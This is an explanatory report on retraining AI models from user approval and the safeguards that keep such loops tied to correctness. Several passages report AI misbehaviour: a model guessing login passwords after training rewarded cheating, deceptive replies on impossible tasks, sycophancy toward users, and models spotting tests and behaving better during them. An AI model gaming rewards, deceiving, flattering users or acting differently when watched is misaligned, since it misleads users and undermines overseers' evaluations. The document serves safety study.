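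Wei and colleagues then modelled the loop with simulated choosers whose preferences move slightly towards the generator's average output after each round. When they retrained an image generator only on the pictures chosen, the choosers' initial preference decided the outcome. A strong initial preference for aeroplanes alone raised that class from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an equally strong preference for cats moved the output towards cats. When 90% of the training data was real pictures, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

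The changing preferences probably contributed little to this result, because they moved only 1% of the way in each round, and Ferbach and colleagues saw the same takeover by aeroplanes with fixed preferences. The mathematical guarantee that real data prevents a takeover is much weaker than the experiment suggests. With the experiment's settings, the proof would apply only if chosen outputs made up less than about one in ten billion training examples. They made up one in ten in the experiment, so its result is the better guide.

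Real users' preferences don't always move towards what a model offers. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to enjoy relationship-seeking chatbots less but still wanted AI companionship. Training a model on these users' ratings could therefore change its behaviour differently than training it on their return visits.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety tests should follow people over time because harm can build up through replies that each look acceptable. Their example is someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them. The person's later questions then partly reflect the earlier answers. Research on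 social media supports the general mechanism. In one study they cite, people who received approval for posts expressing moral outrage went on to post more of them. Li and colleagues present the idea that the same mechanism applies to AI as a hypothesis, and they also cite evidence that AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness.

The most worrying change for a data flywheel would be users checking answers less carefully. Suppose users come to trust the assistant and become half as likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. Acceptance of plain answers would rise from 78% to 89% without any change in the model. Each additional correct answer in a hundred would then add 0.3 acceptances instead of 0.6, so the log would contain less information about accuracy just as the product appeared to improve.

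People can also become more careful, but as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest, they need to find out when they were wrong.

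## Checks that tie the loop to correctness

Developers can be in the same position as those users, because a log of acceptances doesn't show which accepted answers were wrong. The usual A/B test doesn't show it either. If the test counts acceptances, the difference between two versions is

$$\Delta A = \Delta q\,(a_R - a_W) + q'\,\Delta a_R + (1-q')\,\Delta a_W$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change from the old version to the new one, and $q'$ is the new version's accuracy. In the earlier example, switching from plain to polished answers lowers acceptance by 6 points because accuracy falls. It raises acceptance by 3.5 points because users accept more of the right answers, and by 12 points because they accept more of the wrong ones. The test measures only the total, a gain of 9.5 points to 87.5%. An assistant that gave plain answers and was right 95.8% of the time would have the same acceptance rate.

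To tell the two apart, someone has to grade the answers directly. If experts graded about 150 random answers from each group, the drop from 80% to 70% correct would be twice its standard error. For a one-point drop to reach that threshold, they would have to grade about 13,000 from each group.

### Changing what training rewards

Expert labels catch confident errors that ordinary users believe, such as a wrong drug dose. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports that this led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI defined that behaviour itself, but the definition didn't depend on whether users liked the replies. Experts are too slow and expensive to cover most topics, though, and they can all miss the same error.

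Automatic tests are cheaper when an answer can be run, as code can. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding correctness improved accuracy and misled people far less often than rewarding approval did. But tests don't cover everything, and a capable model may find a way around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that opened on a login screen, supplied no password and rewarded the model for guessing common ones. In later tests on other tasks with login screens, the model tried to guess the credentials every time. Anthropic then audited its training environments for computer use and found that around half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It removed these from future runs until it could improve them. It had missed the problem partly because it had checked the environments with older, less capable models,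 so developers need to repeat such checks as their models improve.

Training can also reward a model for admitting that it can't do a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes doing this with tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. Compared with the earlier model o3, the share of deceptive replies fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% on questions about a missing image. These tests closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, where the share that the model recognised rose from 44% to 53%.

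Measuring outcomes later catches errors that users discover after giving approval. The best evidence is a simulated shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues, in which delaying customers' judgement until they knew what they had bought removed the reward for false claims. The method misses outcomes that nobody records, and recorded outcomes can be affected by other causes. It is also slow, so a developer with a fast loop may do better to use later outcomes to audit its quick signals, for example by checking each month whether the edits programmers accepted led to fewer bug reports.

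A developer can also count users' approval toward the reward only if an answer passes a quality check. In the two-style example, if the check passes every right answer, training favours the plain style only when the check stops more than 63% of wrong ones. This is the same threshold as when running the code exposes errors. If each error the check catches scores −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 38%. Polished errors may be harder to catch, which would raise both thresholds.

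The evidence for such checks is indirect. When Jin and colleagues removed their filters, they lost most of the gain from users' feedback, but part of the filtering relied on a reward model, which can also score a well-written error above a correct answer.

### Limiting how far training can go

A penalty for distance from a reference model restrains every kind of change, including faults that nobody has thought of. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the KL divergence between the new model and the reference is $D$, the share of replies with any given trait can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points.

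But divergence adds up over the length of a reply. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.01, the total is 2 and the bound is 100 points, which is no limit. The penalty and mixing in original data also both hold back improvements as much as faults. Meta used a penalty with a moving reference, and version 12 of its social chat model still overfitted.

Limiting the weight of user feedback is more specific. In the earlier example of an honest and a flattering reply, the main reward favoured the honest one by $m = 0.3$ and user approval favoured the flattering one by $a = 0.5$. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the honest reply wins when

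$$w < \frac{m}{m+a}$$

Here approval can have a weight of up to 37.5%. If the main reward barely distinguishes the replies, with $m = 0.05$, the limit falls to 9%. A single cap is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users are also most likely to believe a wrong answer.

Meta's experiment with Love reactions is the best evidence that the weight on approval matters. Helpfulness fell more with the larger weight, but even the smaller one led to more unnecessary goodbyes.

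GPT-5 uses a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness. OpenAI doesn't say how heavily it weights each signal, so it is unclear how much protection the correctness signal provides.

### Testing a model before release

A fixed evaluation set catches declines in a model's abilities while users stay happy, as Meta's benchmark of short Python programs did. It must stay out of the training data, or the model may reproduce memorised answers. When the questions come from a product's own users, excluding all of a user's conversations from training is safer than excluding single ones, because people ask the same thing more than once. A fixed set misses faults that nobody thought to test and becomes less useful as requests change. Models can also detect many such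 tests and may behave better during them.

OpenAI therefore also replays real conversations. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow training, removes the last reply, has the new model write another, and grades the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often each fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

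The details are less reassuring for a data flywheel. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at types of harmful content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But across all 20 faults tracked for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Sycophancy wasn't among the 20, and the forecasts for two closely related faults pointed the wrong way:

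| Fault, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences. A replay also covers only one reply, in a conversation the user had with an older model, so it can't show people gradually adapting to the new one.

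Sampling is also likely to miss rare faults. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in ten million. In a product with 500 million conversations a week, that fault would occur about 50 times a week.

Newer models may also make replays less realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. The drop in flags was about as large among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, though a model can be aware of a test without its reasoning showing it.

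### OpenAI's release rules since April 2025

Before the GPT-4o episode, the safety tests that could block a ChatGPT release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" trial before launch.

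The first rule most directly addresses what went wrong, but it leaves the decision to OpenAI, which has set no public threshold for how serious a concern must be. Opt-in trials help with faults that volunteers notice, but volunteers may be unusually tolerant or enthusiastic. BlenderBot's first users, for instance, were a poor guide to the people who arrived after its launch.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* later reported safety results for a routine update to an existing model.

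A slower rollout would have limited the damage in April 2025. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 5 million people would have received the sycophantic version, probably enough for complaints to appear. OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra more gradually inside the company, requiring it to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. A staged rollout still misses harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts.

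Rolling back quickly once someone notices a fault shortens users' exposure to it. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. After the old weights are restored, the log still contains the withdrawn version's replies and users' approval of them. The developer has to exclude this data, or the next model may learn the same fault. That requires recording which checkpoint wrote each reply.

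### Measuring sycophancy on real traffic

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy, using messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke it. The average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, in which sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. This kind of A/B test can detect drift towards seeking users' approval because it measures sycophancy in the replies rather than how many users liked them.

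However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the later scores, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to produce sycophancy that the grader misses. Having people grade some of the same replies would help show whether this happened. OpenAI did this for factual accuracy, and its automatic grader agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. That grader found 44% fewer replies with a major factual error from the fast model than from GPT-4o.

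Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. The rate was 9% overall, 25% for relationship advice and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

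Anthropic turned these patterns of pushback into synthetic training conversations. It then tested new models by having them continue real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test favours new models because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures, and a new model may fail on different ones. Anthropic also cautions that many things changed between the models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

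These figures aren't comparable between the companies. OpenAI's offline score comes from messages chosen to provoke sycophancy, while Anthropic's 9% is a share of all conversations about personal guidance, and each company used its own grader. A low score isn't always good, since a model can overcorrect. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but also tracks "wet blanket" responses.

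Both companies have found a safer way to use users' reactions, as a guide to where to look for faults. OpenAI has AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations. OpenAI doesn't use mood as a training target here, so training doesn't directly reward the model for keeping users cheerful. OpenAI also builds tests from answers that users flagged as false and checks whether new models repeat the errors.

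The results of these tests depend on whether they count errors per claim or per reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per reply. Searches that start from complaints or bad moods also miss users who were misled but happy with the answer.

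### Keeping some users on an old model

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. A long-term control group avoids this by keeping a random set of users on an older model for months while everyone else gets the updates. For a product that retrains every five hours, one month would cover about 144 rounds.

The best evidence comes from a Facebook experiment in which switching off quality rules looked good after a month but bad after two years. The experiment withheld rules rather than model updates, but the method is the same.

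A control group doesn't help if the developer compares only approval. In the earlier example of nineteen rounds of retraining, acceptance rose as accuracy fell, so comparing acceptance alone would make the drift look like a success unless someone also graded the answers for accuracy.

A control group can also reveal changes in the users. In an earlier example, growing trust made people half as likely to reject any answer. If the developer in that example gives both groups the same plain answers for a day, the control group accepts 30% of the wrong ones and the other group accepts 65%. Because the answers are identical, the difference must come from what each group has become used to.

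The drawbacks are that the developer has to run an extra model and withhold improvements from some users. The developer would still have to give the control group urgent safety fixes, which would make the old model a less exact baseline. The developer also needs ordinary monitoring to catch sudden faults, such as the drop in Composer's editing rate.

The table compares the safeguards by whether they can catch an error that users don't notice, and how soon.

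| Check | Catches errors users miss? | Earliest warning | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Yes | Before training | OpenAI's before-and-after figures |
| Tests that run the code | Yes | Before training | Strong, if the model can't cheat the tests |
| Outcomes measured later | Only those that come to light | Days to years | Good, but from simulated customers |
| Approval behind a quality check | Those the check catches | Before training | Indirect |
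| Limits on distance and on approval's weight | They limit the drift without revealing it | None | Meta's test of the weight |
| Fixed evaluation sets | Yes, on the topics tested | Before release | Good for known abilities |
| Replayed conversations | Yes, if the fault is common | Before release | Good for harmful content, poor for reliance and false claims |
| Staged rollout and rollback | Rarely | Hours to days | Fast for obvious faults |
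| Long-term control group | Yes, if someone grades the answers | Months | Good, but from social media |

### European and American rules

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The rule would clearly apply to a hiring tool that learned from recruiters' choices among the candidates it had ranked highest. Coding assistants and social chatbots generally fall outside it.

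The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

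The wording of this part of Article 15 fits a system that changes during use better than one that its developer retrains separately and releases as a new version, so it isn't clear how many flywheels it will cover. It also concerns biased outputs, which may not include a persuasive error that misleads everyone equally. Another part of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to stay appropriately accurate throughout their lifetime, which may prove more useful against drift towards answers that win approval.

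The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and their risks, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and what results the model must achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

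This ties retraining to correctness more firmly than the European rule does. If the plan requires an updated stroke detector to find a certain share of confirmed strokes, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that finds fewer, however much radiologists like it. But general chatbots are mostly outside the system, even though people ask them medical questions, because their makers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer can specify in advance, and specifying them would be difficult for a loop that learns whatever its users reward.
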